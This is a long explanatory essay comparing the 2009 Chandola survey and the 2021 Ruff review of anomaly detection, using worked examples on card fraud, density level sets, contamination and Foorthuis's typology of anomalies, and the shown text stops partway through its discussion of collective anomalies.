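# Two reviews of anomaly detection and the missing general definition of an anomaly

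## What anomaly detection is, and the two texts that teach it

Anomaly detection, a part of statistics and machine learning, is the search for observations that depart from what is normal. Banks use it to detect stolen cards, network operators to detect intruders, hospitals to find disease in scans and factories to find faulty parts. Writers in different fields may call an anomaly an outlier, a novelty or an exception.

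*Anomaly Detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009) describes a shopper whose weekly card bill is usually $100 but reaches $1,000 in Christmas week. If the same shopper made a $1,000 purchase in July, most people would want the bank to look at it. The purchase is anomalous because of the combination of amount and month, since the shopper spends as much every December and it is normal to shop in July. The paper calls this a contextual anomaly: an observation that is anomalous in one context and normal in another. A program that uses amounts and ignores dates, however sophisticated, has to flag both the December and July payments or neither.

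### The two texts

Students often first learn about anomaly detection from two long overviews. The article with the card example, here called the 2009 survey, appeared in *ACM Computing Surveys*, a computer science journal, in July 2009. Chandola and two colleagues at the University of Minnesota wrote it for people in many fields, hoping to show how a technique developed for one area could be used in another. They argued that most earlier surveys covered only a single application or research tradition. They sorted the techniques into six families and explained what each family must assume about normal and anomalous data to work. Their web page for the survey has recorded 384,683 hits, a rough sign of its reach, since one reader can load the page several times.

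Eleven years later, Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues attempted a new synthesis in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*. The preprint dates from September 2020 and the final version from 2021, so this report calls it "the 2021 review". In the intervening years, researchers had turned to deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks to learn which features of the data matter. This raised hopes of detecting anomalies in data that older methods couldn't handle, such as microscope scans of tissue, several gigapixels in size, that pathologists examine for cancer. New methods and surveys of them appeared quickly, but the surveys covered only deep methods. Ruff and colleagues found no integrated treatment of deep methods and older work, particularly kernel methods, which compare data points using a similarity function that the researcher chooses in advance.

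The eight authors, several of them in Berlin, wrote for machine-learning researchers and practitioners. Readers need some probability theory and optimisation to follow the review, though it also works through two practical examples. The authors admit to a slightly biased view that draws on their own research, and some of the deep methods they discuss are their own.

### An older quarrel

Both reviews cite Edgeworth's *On Discordant Observations*, from April 1887, as a forerunner. It defined its subject as observations that seem to follow a different "law of frequency" from the ones around them. Edgeworth, then a lecturer at King's College London, was addressing a practical problem. Astronomers averaged repeated measurements, and a single wild reading could spoil the average. Stone, Chauvenet and Peirce had already proposed rules for discarding such readings. Airy, as Edgeworth understood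 him, held that probability theory could supply no such rule and that astronomers had to rely on common sense.

Edgeworth thought much of the quarrel would end once people saw that different rules suit different hypotheses about where the odd reading came from. He illustrated this with sums of ten random digits, which are usually near 45. If the only possible error is adding or subtracting 100, then in the series 45, 23, 31, 50, 42, 45, 136, the 136 must be an error, because ten digits cannot add up to that much. The 23 must be genuine, although he put the odds against such a total at about 100 to 1.

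If the record keeper instead sometimes writes down the sum or difference of two totals, nobody can say for certain whether 73 is a mistake in the series 50, 54, 41, 73, 46, 38, 49. A total of ten digits can reach 73, at odds of about 250 to 1 against, but the slip can also produce it. In Edgeworth's remaining case, none of the readings are mistakes, but some are far less precise than others, so a wild value should get less weight in the average. Settling any of these cases requires some knowledge of how errors arise, not just how rare a value is.

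Edgeworth also identified the mistake of judging the most deviant of many values as if it were the only one. The digit 7 appears less often than expected in the first 608 digits of pi, and the mathematician Augustus De Morgan seemed to treat the shortage as more than chance. The odds against a shortage that large are about 45 to 1 for a single digit considered alone. But De Morgan had picked the most deviant of ten digits, and Edgeworth put the odds in that case at only about 5 to 1. The mistake matters more now, because a bank that monitors a million accounts is picking the most deviant of a million.

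Edgeworth wanted to keep odd readings from distorting the average. By 2009, people were looking for the odd readings themselves. Chandola and colleagues distinguish anomaly detection from noise removal because noise hinders the analyst, while an anomaly is something the analyst wants to know about, such as a theft, a tumour or a failing spacecraft sensor.

### Scores, errors and features

A typical detector gives each observation an anomaly score, which is higher the more anomalous the observation looks. Somebody then chooses a threshold, and every observation that scores at or above it raises an alarm. The false alarm rate is the share of normal observations that raise an alarm, and the miss rate is the share of anomalies that do not.

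Suppose three legitimate payments score 1, 2 and 4, and two fraudulent ones score 3 and 5. Flagging payments that score 3 or more catches both frauds but also flags one of the three legitimate payments. Raising the threshold to 5 removes that false alarm but misses one of the frauds. No threshold classifies all five correctly, because one legitimate payment scores higher than one of the frauds.

Researchers who want to compare detectors without choosing a threshold usually report the AUC, the "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of anomalies caught against the false alarm rate as the threshold falls. The area under it equals the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal observation, with ties counting half. The five payments above form six pairs of a fraud and a normal payment, and the fraud scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about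 83%. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

Ruff and colleagues warn that AUC makes a detector look too good when anomalies are very rare. Suppose a bank handles a million payments a day, 100 of them fraudulent, and its detector misses 10% of the frauds and flags 1% of the honest payments. The bank then gets 90 real alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is a real fraud. Chandola and colleagues describe the same problem in computer security, where a few per cent of false alarms among millions of records can overwhelm an analyst.

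The right threshold therefore depends on what happens after an alarm. Ruff and colleagues contrast a fraud team that can investigate only a fixed number of alarms a day with a card company that blocks the card automatically. The team wants as many real frauds as possible among the alarms it investigates, while the company has to cap its false alarms because each one angers a customer.

Many detectors derive the score from a density, which is probability per unit of length, area or volume at a point. Suppose the shopper's 51 ordinary weeks are spread evenly between $75 and $125, and her Christmas weeks between $900 and $1,100. The density over the whole year is then about 0.02 per dollar near $100 and about 0.0001 per dollar near $1,000. If low density means a high score, the July and Christmas payments get the same high score. Using a separate density for each week of the year gives them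 different scores, because the density near $1,000 is 0.005 per dollar in Christmas week and almost zero in July.

The detector could make that distinction only because it had the date. A feature map, or representation, is the function that turns raw data into the numbers a detector works on. A person can choose sensible features for card payments by hand, such as the amount, the week and perhaps the shop. Doing this for a photograph with millions of pixels is slow, and the result is often poor. The "shallow" methods in the title of the 2021 review use a feature map that somebody fixed in advance, while in the deep methods a neural network learns it from data.

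### Learning with and without labels

Detectors also differ in what they learn from. A label marks an observation as normal or anomalous, and labelling is slow because an expert usually has to do it by hand. Labels for anomalies are even harder to get. Card companies have records of past fraud, but engineers can't deliberately crash aircraft to collect examples. Both texts distinguish unsupervised, semi-supervised and supervised detection, but they disagree on what "semi-supervised" means.

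| What the detector learns from | Chandola and colleagues | Ruff and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled data | unsupervised | unsupervised |
| Labelled normal data only | semi-supervised | in effect unsupervised |
| Much unlabelled data and a few labelled examples, normal and anomalous | no separate name | semi-supervised |
| Labelled normal and anomalous data throughout | supervised | supervised |

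Ruff and colleagues call the 2009 usage "confusing terminology", partly because data that someone has checked and found entirely normal is rare. Researchers usually assume that most of a data set is normal and accept some contamination, meaning unnoticed anomalies in the training data. They then model the data much as they would with no labels. Chandola and colleagues partly concede this when they note that many of their semi-supervised techniques can run on a sample of unlabelled data if it contains few anomalies and the model can tolerate them.

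Because of this difference, comparing two "semi-supervised" scores can be misleading. A detector that is semi-supervised in the 2009 sense is trained without any anomalies. In the 2021 sense, it may well have been trained on a few, and Ruff and colleagues report that even a few can improve detection considerably.

The two reviews take similar views of full supervision. Chandola and colleagues leave it out of their survey because it is largely ordinary prediction with classes of very uneven size. Ruff and colleagues consider it strictly a classification task if the labelled anomalies represent all future anomalies, which they seldom do because anything that is not normal counts as an anomaly, including kinds nobody has seen yet.

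### What the definitions leave open

That last remark depends on what "normal" means. Chandola and colleagues define anomalies as patterns that "do not conform to a well defined notion of normal behavior". Ruff and colleagues define an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality". Both definitions seem reasonable, but neither specifies what determines normality, so the bank can't use them alone to decide what to do about July. It still has to decide whose behaviour sets the standard (this shopper's, or that of all its customers, among whom a $1,000 week may be routine), over what period, and how large a departure counts as considerable.

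One view, roughly that of the 2009 survey, is that what counts as an anomaly depends on the application. A fraud department might call a July payment an anomaly while a marketing department looking at the same payment does not. The 2021 review gives a more mathematical definition, under which the payment is anomalous if it has very low density under the probability distribution of normal behaviour. But the probabilities depend on what the bank records, as the example of the missing date showed, so one could argue that what counts as an anomaly depends on how the data is represented.

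The remaining answer, which is close to Edgeworth's, is that whether a payment is an anomaly depends on the mechanism that generated it, which here means whether the shopper or a thief made it. If the shopper buys a refrigerator, the payment is improbable but genuine. A thief who has studied her habits and spends $100 a week makes payments that look ordinary, and those are the ones the bank most needs to find.

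## The 2009 survey's view that the application decides what is anomalous

Chandola and colleagues give six reasons why it is difficult to find anomalies by defining a region of normal behaviour and flagging whatever falls outside it. This is the obvious approach if an anomaly is a pattern that does not conform to normal behaviour.

It is hard to draw a region that covers all normal behaviour, and its edge is blurred, so observations near the edge may be misclassified on either side. Criminals adapt to make their behaviour look normal. Normal behaviour also changes over time, so a region that fits this year's data may not fit next year's. Labelled examples are scarce, and noise often resembles the anomalies that the analyst wants to find. Finally, what counts as an anomaly differs from field to field. A small change in body temperature may signal illness, while a change of similar size in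 a share price may be ordinary trading.

Most of these would be problems even if everybody agreed on what an anomaly was. Scarce labels and cunning thieves, for example, make anomalies hard to find. The difference between fields bears more directly on the definition, but the example of temperatures and share prices is weaker than it looks. Two degrees is a large change for a human body and 2% is a small one for a share, so a doctor and a trader might both be able to use the same rule, such as flagging any change several times larger than the usual variation in their own data.

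A better argument for the view starts from the analyst's interests. Card fraud, break-ins and mechanical breakdowns leave very different traces in data. According to Chandola and colleagues, they all interest the analyst, and this relevance to real life is a key feature of anomalies. In a network of sensors, for example, an odd reading can come from a broken sensor or from an event such as an intrusion. A maintenance engineer wants to find the broken sensors and a security guard wants to find the intruders, but a detector that only lists odd readings gives them both the same list.

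Detectors usually rely on anomalies being rare, but Chandola and colleagues note that traffic from a computer worm can be more frequent than the normal traffic on a network. A detector that looked for rare traffic would then flag the legitimate messages. The worm counts as the anomaly because the network's owner wants to get rid of it. The worm may still be rare compared with last month's traffic, but somebody has to choose last month as the standard, and to choose well they need to know what the network is for.

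Card companies can similarly compare a payment with the same customer's earlier payments or with other payments made in the same area. A $400 dinner may be unusual for the customer but common in the area. Chandola and colleagues describe both approaches without calling either correct, though they mention that the first is resource-intensive because every payment requires a query to a central database.

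The 2009 survey concludes that the general problem of anomaly detection is not easy to solve and that most existing techniques solve one specific formulation of it. The formulation depends on the kind of data, the available labels and the type of anomaly to be detected, and the application often determines all three. Hospitals typically have labelled records from healthy patients only, and missing a disease can do serious harm. Card companies have labelled records of past payments and need to detect fraud as soon as it happens. A method that suits one may be of little use to the other.

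### Point, contextual and collective anomalies

Formulating the problem includes deciding which type of anomaly to detect. Chandola and colleagues distinguish three types. A point anomaly is a single observation that is odd compared with the rest of the data, such as a very large payment in a file that records only amounts. This is the simplest type, and most research has concentrated on it.

The $1,000 week in July is a contextual anomaly, and so is a summer temperature of 35°F (about 2°C) in a place where it would be normal in winter. To find such cases, an analyst divides the recorded attributes into two sets. Contextual attributes, such as the month or the latitude and longitude, determine which observations are comparable. The detector then looks for unusual values in the behavioural attributes, such as the temperature or the rainfall.

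Chandola and colleagues write that the analyst has to specify the context as part of formulating the problem. There are then two ways to find anomalies, and both require a known context. The analyst can apply a method for point anomalies inside each context, for instance by comparing each mobile phone user's calls with that user's other calls. Alternatively, the analyst can fit a model that predicts the behaviour from the context, such as a curve that gives the expected temperature for each month, and flag observations far from the prediction.

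In a collective anomaly, a group of related observations is odd together, although each may be normal alone. One example is a heart trace in which a low value that is common in the trace lasts abnormally long, which is a sign of a premature heartbeat. Another is the sequence buffer-overflow, ssh, ftp in a computer's event log. A buffer overflow is a programming fault that attackers can exploit, ssh is a way of logging in remotely, and ftp is a way of transferring files. Each of these occurs elsewhere in the log without being an anomaly, but together they match a typical attack in which somebody breaks in over the web and copies data to another machine.

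The types can overlap, since a group of observations may be odd only in a particular context. Any data set can contain point anomalies, but collective anomalies can occur only where the observations are related, for example by order, location or links in a network.

Chandola and colleagues leave methods for collective anomalies out of the published article because these methods are very different and need a separate discussion. Their longer technical report, issued in August 2007, has a section on these methods. The omission is substantial because, as they observe, the interesting anomalies in most applications are complex, whereas most research on algorithms has dealt with simple ones. They say that methods for point anomalies do not apply at all to detecting intruders from the sequence of requests that programs make to an operating system.

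### What the six families assume

Each of the six families of methods rests on its own assumption, so an analyst can check whether that assumption fits the application before choosing a method. The choice matters little when the data are easy. Chandola and colleagues expect all six families to succeed when normal points form a tight cluster, the very few anomalies lie far from it, and a representative sample of normal data is available for training.

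Classification methods assume that a classifier can learn to tell normal from anomalous observations using the given features. If the normal data come with several labels, the analyst trains a classifier for each normal class, and an observation that no classifier accepts is an anomaly. If there is only one label, the method draws a boundary around the normal data. One version finds the smallest sphere that contains all the training points. Another trains a neural network to compress and rebuild each observation, and uses the average squared difference between the original and the copy as the anomaly score.

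Chandola and colleagues describe normal points in many small clusters that together form a ring, with a few anomalies in the middle. A method that uses one label for all normal points may draw a circle around the whole ring and classify the anomalies inside it as normal. A method that uses a separate label for each cluster might detect them, but somebody has to supply those labels.

Nearest-neighbour methods assume that normal observations occur in dense neighbourhoods and that anomalies lie far from their closest neighbours. The basic method scores an observation by its distance to its *k*th nearest neighbour, for a *k* the analyst chooses. Researchers have used it to look for land mines in satellite images and for electrical faults in large generators. It needs no model of how the data arose, and it would find the anomalies in the middle of the ring because they are far from everything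 else.

The assumption fails when a normal observation has few neighbours or when anomalies have many. If a gang makes the same fraudulent purchase fifty times, each purchase has forty-nine close neighbours. The method also depends on a sensible measure of distance, which is hard to define for complex data such as networks. When the data has many attributes, distances may no longer separate normal observations from anomalies.

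**Clustering.** Methods in this family first sort the data into groups of similar observations. They rest on one of three assumptions, and Chandola and colleagues are careful to keep these apart:

- Normal observations belong to a cluster and anomalies belong to none. The detector flags whatever is left over after clustering, which is no use with the many algorithms that force every observation into some cluster.
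- Normal observations lie close to the centre of their nearest cluster and anomalies lie far from it. The distance to the centre is the score, so anomalies that form a cluster of their own get low scores.
- Normal observations belong to large, dense clusters and anomalies to small or sparse ones. The detector flags every cluster whose size or density is below a threshold.

The threshold on size and density was meant to catch anomalies that cluster together, but it can work only while the clusters are small. If the anomalies in the middle of the ring form a tight cluster of significant size, Chandola and colleagues expect both clustering and nearest-neighbour methods to treat them as normal.

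Statistical methods assume that normal observations fall in the high-probability regions of a stochastic model, which gives the probability of different values, and that anomalies fall in the low-probability regions. The analyst fits the model to the data and tests how well each observation agrees with it. The simplest version uses a Gaussian, or bell curve, and flags anything more than three standard deviations from the mean. About 99.7% of the values from a Gaussian lie within that range, so the rule flags roughly three normal observations in a thousand.

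Those figures mean little if the data do not follow a bell curve, and real data with many attributes often do not. An analyst can avoid choosing a curve by using a histogram, which counts how many training observations fall into each interval, or bin. Bins that are too narrow cause false alarms because many normal observations land in empty ones, while bins that are too wide hide anomalies among normal observations. Analysts often handle several attributes by making a separate histogram for each, which misses rare combinations of common values. In a file of benefit claims, a nine-year-old with an old-age pension would not be flagged, because children and old-age pensions are both common in the file.

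Information-theoretic methods assume that anomalies cause irregularities in the information content of a data set. The analyst measures the complexity C(D) of the data D, for instance by the size of the file after compression, and then looks for the smallest set of observations I whose removal makes the reduction in complexity, C(D) − C(D − I), as large as possible. Keeping I small conflicts with making the reduction large, because removing more observations usually simplifies the data further, so there is no single best answer.

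Trying every subset is also infeasible except for tiny data sets, since even 100 observations have more than 10^30 subsets, so practical versions search only approximately. The assumption fails when the anomalies are too few to affect the measure. Chandola and colleagues warn that such measures often detect anomalies only when there are a significant number of them, which is a problem for an analyst looking for a single theft.

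Spectral methods, the remaining family, assume that the data can be reduced to fewer dimensions in which normal observations and anomalies look significantly different. A common tool is principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most and least. For example, the readings of two thermometers in the same room rise and fall together, so their average varies a lot and their difference hardly at all. If one day they show 15 and 25 degrees, both readings may be ordinary, but the difference is far too large, and a detector that looks at the directions with little variation will flag it. An analyst who kept only the average would see 20 degrees and notice nothing. The method therefore works only if the anomalies remain visible in the dimensions the analyst keeps.

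Chandola and colleagues reason about the ring and the tight cluster from drawings and report no measurements for them. The drawings are enough to show that no family of methods works on all data, and measurements can show the same.

### Sixteen numbers and three answers

A hypothetical dataset contains ten values from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, five values at 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18, and one value at 2. Which of the sixteen is the most anomalous?

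A single Gaussian fitted to the data has a mean of about 4.8 and a standard deviation of about 6.6. The value 18 ranks as the most anomalous because it is furthest from the mean, but at 2.0 standard deviations it is still within the usual limit of three. The value 2 ranks as the least anomalous of the sixteen because it is closest to the mean, even though there is almost no data around it.

Scoring each value by the distance to its nearest neighbour gives a different answer. The five spread-out values each score 2, and the ten crowded values each score 0.1. The value at 2 scores 1.1, because its nearest neighbour is at 0.9, so it ranks below all five spread-out values.

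That seems wrong for the spread-out values, where a gap of 2 is usual. One correction is to divide each value's distance to its nearest neighbour by that neighbour's distance to its own nearest neighbour. The value 18 is 2 away from 16, and 16 is 2 away from its nearest neighbour, so the ratio is 1. The value 2 is 1.1 away from 0.9, and 0.9 is 0.1 away from 0.8, so the ratio is 11. All the other values have a ratio of 1.

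| Score | Ten crowded values | Five spread-out values | The value 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations from the mean | 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.8 to 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Distance to nearest neighbour | 0.1 | 2 | 1.1 |
| That distance divided by the neighbour's own | 1 | 1 | 11 |

The ratio simplifies the idea behind the local outlier factor (LOF), which Breunig and three colleagues published in 2000. LOF compares the density around an observation with the average density around its *k* nearest neighbours. Chandola and colleagues describe the density as *k* divided by the volume of the smallest sphere around the observation that contains those neighbours. An observation in a sparse region gets a low score if its neighbours are in the same region, and a high score if they are in a dense one.

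Clustering does not help much here. If the analyst joins all values that lie within some fixed distance of each other, no choice of distance leaves the value 2 as the only one without a cluster. Any distance below 1.1 leaves it on its own, but also leaves the spread-out values without a cluster, because they are 2 apart. A distance of 1.1 or more joins the value 2 to the crowd.

LOF does single out the value 2, but only for some choices of *k*. With three neighbours, the method described above gives 2 a score of about 5.8, and no other value scores more than 1.5. With six neighbours, 18 returns to first place with about 7.5, and 2 drops to about 4.3. There are only four other values in 18's group, so its six nearest neighbours include 2 and 0.9, and 0.9 is in the crowd. Compared with these neighbours, 18 looks very isolated. Somebody still has to choose the neighbourhood size, because the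 sixteen numbers do not determine it.

Knowing where the numbers come from would help. If they are hospital waiting times, the manager should look at the patient who waited 18 hours. If they show a machine's power draw, which is low when it is idle and high when it is working, a reading of 2 may mean that it failed to switch off properly. If they are measured leaks from sixteen pipes that should all be close to zero, the engineer will want to see all five large values, and probably the 2 as well. The application view is most persuasive here, because all three rankings are correct calculations on the same data, and which one is useful depends on what somebody intends to do next.

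A general theory may still be possible even if the application decides what is anomalous, and Chandola and colleagues did not claim otherwise. They complained that research had proceeded "without relying on a unified notion of anomalies", which made a theoretical understanding very difficult. As future work, they proposed unifying the assumptions of the different methods in a statistical or machine-learning framework. Ruff and colleagues later attempted this with a definition based on low density. Another critic thought that the field should first sort out the anomalies themselves.

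### Foorthuis's attempt to leave the application out

In *On the Nature and Types of Anomalies* (2020), Foorthuis, a Dutch researcher who had looked for errors in the national register of incomes, argued that people find the concept of an anomaly vague and dependent on the application because anomalies take so many forms, and that nobody had catalogued the forms properly. He had already complained in *A Typology of Data Anomalies* (2018), a shorter paper with fewer types, that existing schemes were either too specific to apply generally or too abstract to explain what anomalies are like or help anyone test an algorithm.

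Schemes for classifying anomalies in time series are specific to that kind of data. They distinguish a brief spike from a lasting jump to a new level, which is useful for a series of temperatures but not for a file of unrelated customers. The 2009 survey's three types, point, contextual and collective anomalies, are more abstract. Foorthuis objects that a point anomaly can be almost any odd single case, and that the types can overlap, since a collective anomaly can also be contextual.

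His alternative classifies anomalies by whether they involve numbers, categories or both, whether the oddness lies in individual values or in a combination of values, and whether it belongs to a single case or to a group. In the examples he found, groups are odd only through a combination of values, so there are three broad classes of anomalies and nine basic types. The table below illustrates them, mostly with his own examples.

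| | Numbers | Categories | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One case with odd individual values | a person recorded as 246 cm tall | a code that occurs only once in a register | a case with both an extreme number and a rare code |
| One case with an odd combination of values | a person who is 182 cm tall and weighs 53 kg | a dog recorded as male, a puppy and pregnant | a common code attached to an income at which it is rare |
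| A group of related cases | a dip in a star's brightness over several hours | a passage in a different style from the rest of a text | a long run of logins in a system log |

Foorthuis divides the nine types into 63 subtypes by also considering how the data are organised (for example, as a table, a time series or a network) and how the values are distributed. He allows that others may find more. The temperature of 35°F in summer would belong in the middle row, because neither the temperature nor the month is odd by itself.

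Foorthuis deliberately leaves measurement errors, unknown causes, domain knowledge and the analyst's choices out of his definitions. He reasons that the true cause of an odd value is often impossible to establish, while anyone can check what the data look like. He concludes that the anomalies in his typology are "universally deviant, regardless of the given problem".

The typology is useful in practice because it lets a researcher say which anomalies a method can find and which it will miss. For example, Foorthuis notes that Grubbs' test, a standard check for extreme values, misses isolated values in the middle of the data. Methods based on plain distance miss cases that are isolated only relative to their own neighbourhood, which is why nearest-neighbour distance ranked the value 2 below the five spread-out ones. Classifying the cases by type can also lead to a repair. In the Dutch income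 register, some records had a common code in a place where that code was rare. A number of these turned out to be errors, and the people responsible improved the software.

However, the typology depends more on the analyst than it seems to. Foorthuis shows that an anomaly's type can change with how the data are recorded. A sudden jump in a time series is an odd combination of time and value, but if the analyst replaces each value with its difference from the previous one, the jump becomes a single extreme number. To avoid this, Foorthuis takes the original data set as the starting point, or the new one if somebody has transformed the data beforehand. But it is not always clear which data set is the original. In their account of mobile phone fraud, Chandola and colleagues point out that call data have no inherent basic form, since calls can be grouped by hour, day, user or area. A burst of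 forty calls in an hour is a group of cases in a file that lists every call, but a single large number in a file of hourly totals.

Foorthuis accepts that an analyst may also have to set an arbitrary threshold for how infrequent a code must be to count as an anomaly. He suggests that researchers should test their methods on the subtypes relevant to their own field, and that a data manager might ignore cases that are odd only within their neighbourhood because the deviations are so subtle. He also mentions anomalies that his approach does not cover unless somebody supplies extra rules or labelled examples. These include some that matter in shipping, where an inspector may want to know about a ship that has changed its flag without declaring it.

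These concessions point to the main objection to the typology, that a type describes how an observation differs from other data but not whether the difference matters. The hospital manager can call the wait of 18 hours an extreme value, and the engineer can call the reading of 2 an isolated value in the middle. Both names are accurate and would remain so if the manager and the engineer exchanged data, but neither name helps them decide which value to look at first.

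Two stars that Foorthuis discusses show how much the definition of an anomaly depends on the application. The light of WASP-47 dips by about 1% for a couple of hours when a planet passes in front of it. The light of KIC 8462852 dips irregularly by up to 22% for days, and astronomers have suggested dust, fragments of comets and a structure built by aliens as the cause. In Foorthuis's typology, the short dip is a temporary change within one series, and KIC 8462852 is a series with a deviant shape compared with those of other stars. Astronomers searching for planets want to find the 1% dips, but to see why KIC 8462852 is strange, they have to treat those same dips as normal.

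## The 2021 review's definition of an anomaly as a low-probability observation

Ruff and colleagues' definition can apply to both stars. An astronomer first chooses the distribution that counts as normal, and any observation with a low probability under it is an anomaly. If normal means the steady light of a single star, the 1% dip of WASP-47 is improbable and therefore anomalous. If it means the light of stars in general, some of which have planets, a brief 1% dip is much less surprising, but the 22% dips of KIC 8462852 still look very strange.

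The main attraction of this approach is that most of the variation between applications is confined to what counts as normal. For a bank, normal can mean genuine payments, for a factory, measurements of sound parts, and for a hospital, readings from healthy patients. Once normal is defined, finding fraud, faults and disease is the same mathematical problem, so a result proved for one holds for the others.

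### From the normal law to a detector

The definition starts from the data space, which is the set of all possible observations. For a bank, this might be every combination of an amount and a date. Ruff and colleagues assume that there is a probability distribution on this space, P+, which they describe as the "ground-truth law of normal behavior" in the task. If this normal law has a density p+(x), the anomalies are the observations in the set

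A = {x : p+(x) ≤ τ},

where τ (tau) is a threshold low enough that normal observations rarely fall in A.

This only works if normal observations are concentrated, meaning that for some threshold, the region where their density exceeds it is not empty and has a small volume. Ruff and colleagues call this the concentration assumption. It does not require all normal observations to lie within fixed limits. A standard Gaussian (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) gives some probability to every interval, but about 95% of its values lie between −1.96 and 1.96. Anomalies don't have to be concentrated and may occur anywhere.

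The assumption can fail. If a bank's customers are equally likely to pay at any minute of the hour, the density is the same everywhere, so no threshold can separate usual minutes from unusual ones.

An analyst can set τ indirectly by choosing α, the share of normal observations that may fall outside the normal region. The density level set is then the smallest region that holds a probability of at least 1 − α. For the standard Gaussian and α = 5%, it is the interval from −1.96 to 1.96. The density at both ends, about 0.058, is the threshold τ.

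Other regions also hold 95% of the probability. The interval from −1.75 to 2.33 is one, but it is longer, at 4.08, because it replaces the values between −1.96 and −1.75 with less probable ones between 1.96 and 2.33. A region that replaces high-density values with low-density ones must be larger to hold the same probability, so the smallest region is the one where the density exceeds a threshold.

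If a density is flat at exactly the level of the threshold, including or excluding the flat part can change the region by an arbitrarily large amount, as *Optimal rates for plug-in estimators of density level sets* points out. The shopper's density over the whole year was flat between $900 and $1,100, so a tiny change in the threshold could make all her Christmas weeks anomalous or none of them.

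The detector accepts observations inside the level set and raises an alarm for those outside. To rank observations as well, the analyst can use the negative logarithm of the density as the anomaly score. For the standard Gaussian this is x²/2 + 0.92, which gives about 0.9 for a reading of 0, 2.8 for 1.96 and 5.4 for 3. Any other strictly decreasing function of the density would give the same ranking.

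With real data, the analyst can estimate the density from the training records and set the threshold so that a share α of those records falls at or below it. With 1,000 records and α = 5%, the 50 records with the lowest estimated density fall at or below the threshold. Estimating the whole density takes a lot of data, and only the boundary at the threshold is needed, so one-class methods try to learn that boundary directly.

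### The choice of α and the unseen anomalies

Ruff and colleagues acknowledge that people know the normal law, P+, in only a few settings, such as when a law of physics fixes it or when people set it themselves through legislation. In most applications the process behind the data is too complex for this, so the analyst has to estimate P+ from the available records.

The records do not determine α either. Ruff and colleagues recommend a larger α where missing an anomaly has serious consequences, as in medical diagnosis, but warn that the resulting false alarms can be a problem in systems that monitor a constant data stream.

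The term "false alarm" is also ambiguous. If an anomaly is an observation with low density, a healthy patient whose readings fall in the outermost 5% is an anomaly, and the alarm is correct. But Ruff and colleagues count it as a false alarm because, when discussing errors, they treat anomalies as observations from a second distribution, P−. They mention that some authors reserve "anomaly" for observations with a different origin, but they don't adopt this usage because the detection methods are essentially the same.

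The anomaly distribution P− affects which detector is best, even when it is unstated. Suppose that normal readings follow the standard Gaussian and that anomalies are equally likely anywhere between −10 and 10. The share of anomalies that a detector misses is then the length of its normal region divided by 20. The interval from −1.96 to 1.96 misses 19.6% of them and the interval from −1.75 to 2.33 misses 20.4%, although both have a false alarm rate of 5%. If anomalies are uniform, the smallest region for a given false alarm rate also misses the fewest anomalies.

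Now suppose that a machine fault always raises the reading, so that anomalies follow a bell curve of the same width centred on 3. A detector that accepts readings from −1.96 to 1.96 misses about 15% of them. One that flags everything above 1.645 also has a false alarm rate of 5%, but misses only about 9%. It flags a reading of 1.8 and accepts one of −2.5, even though −2.5 has less than a quarter of the density of 1.8 under the distribution of normal readings.

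The best ranking in both cases uses the ratio p−(x)/p+(x), which measures how much more probable a reading is under the anomaly distribution than under the normal law. If p− is constant, this is the same as ranking readings from lowest p+ to highest. The calculation then no longer includes p−, so the assumption that it is constant is easy to overlook.

Several classical methods implicitly assume a uniform P−. Ruff and colleagues point this out for kernel density estimation and the one-class support vector machine (OC-SVM). Kernel density estimation places a small bump on each training record and adds up the bumps to get a density. The OC-SVM learns a boundary around the training records. Neither method needs a description of the anomalies.

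Conversely, according to *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020), a classifier that learns to separate normal records from uniform random noise will recover the density level sets if it has enough data. Without labels, the data provide no direct way to tell which of two estimated level sets is better, but a classifier's errors can be counted. *Learning to Detect Cyber Attacks* (2024) therefore uses a similar connection to turn the task into classifying records as normal or anomalous. It defines the density relative to a reference measure and assumes only that the data's distribution differs from that reference.

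A uniform P− is a reasonable way to express ignorance about a single reading, but it has two drawbacks. The first is that it needs finite limits, which somebody has to choose. If the limits in the example above were −100 and 100 instead of −10 and 10, the calculated miss rate of the same detector would fall from 19.6% to about 2%.

The other drawback is that random noise cannot fill the space when data has many features. Dividing the range of each feature into ten parts gives a million cells for six features, but 10^100 for a hundred, which is more than any practical amount of noise can cover. The 2020 paper agrees that classifying against noise is particularly ineffective in high dimensions, but reports that this no longer seems to hold when a deep network learns from natural images as its examples of anomalies. This suggests that the problem lies partly in the uniform noise.

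### How contamination moves the boundary

Estimating P+ from the training data is reliable only if the data contain no anomalies. If a share η of the records are unnoticed anomalies, the data come from the mixture (1 − η)P+ + ηP−, and the analyst estimates the level sets of that mixture.

For example, 95% of a machine's readings might follow the standard Gaussian while the other 5% come from an early fault and cluster around 4, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Suppose the analyst estimates this mixture perfectly and sets α at 5%. The boundary of the main region moves from ±1.96 to about ±2.07, and a second "normal" region appears between about 3.7 and 4.3. About 72% of the faulty readings fall inside it and raise no alarm.

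Ruff and colleagues note that raising α generally makes a detector more robust to contamination. In this example, setting α a little above 12% puts the threshold above the peak of the faulty cluster, so the detector flags all the faulty readings, along with about 8% of the normal ones. But to know that 12% is enough, the analyst would need to know how common the fault is and how tightly its readings cluster, and could then look for the fault directly.

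Measurement noise also widens the normal region. If each standard Gaussian reading picks up a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the recorded values have a standard deviation of about 1.12, and the 5% boundary moves out to about ±2.19. Some real deviations will then fall inside the normal region.

### Contexts, groups and meanings

The formula can express the 2009 survey's contextual and collective anomalies if the analyst chooses the right distribution. For a contextual anomaly, Ruff and colleagues replace p+(x) with p+(x | t), the conditional density of x given a context t. If x is the price of an Apple share and t is the date, a price of $1 may have been normal before 1997 but was an anomaly in 2021. The shopper's separate densities for each week were also conditional densities.

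A collective anomaly has a low joint density, which is the density of all its members together. Suppose that two successive readings each follow the standard Gaussian and have a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. Each reading in the pairs (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5) is ordinary on its own, so a detector that judged each reading separately would accept both pairs. However, the joint density of the second pair is almost two billion times lower, because the reading hardly ever changes so much in one step.

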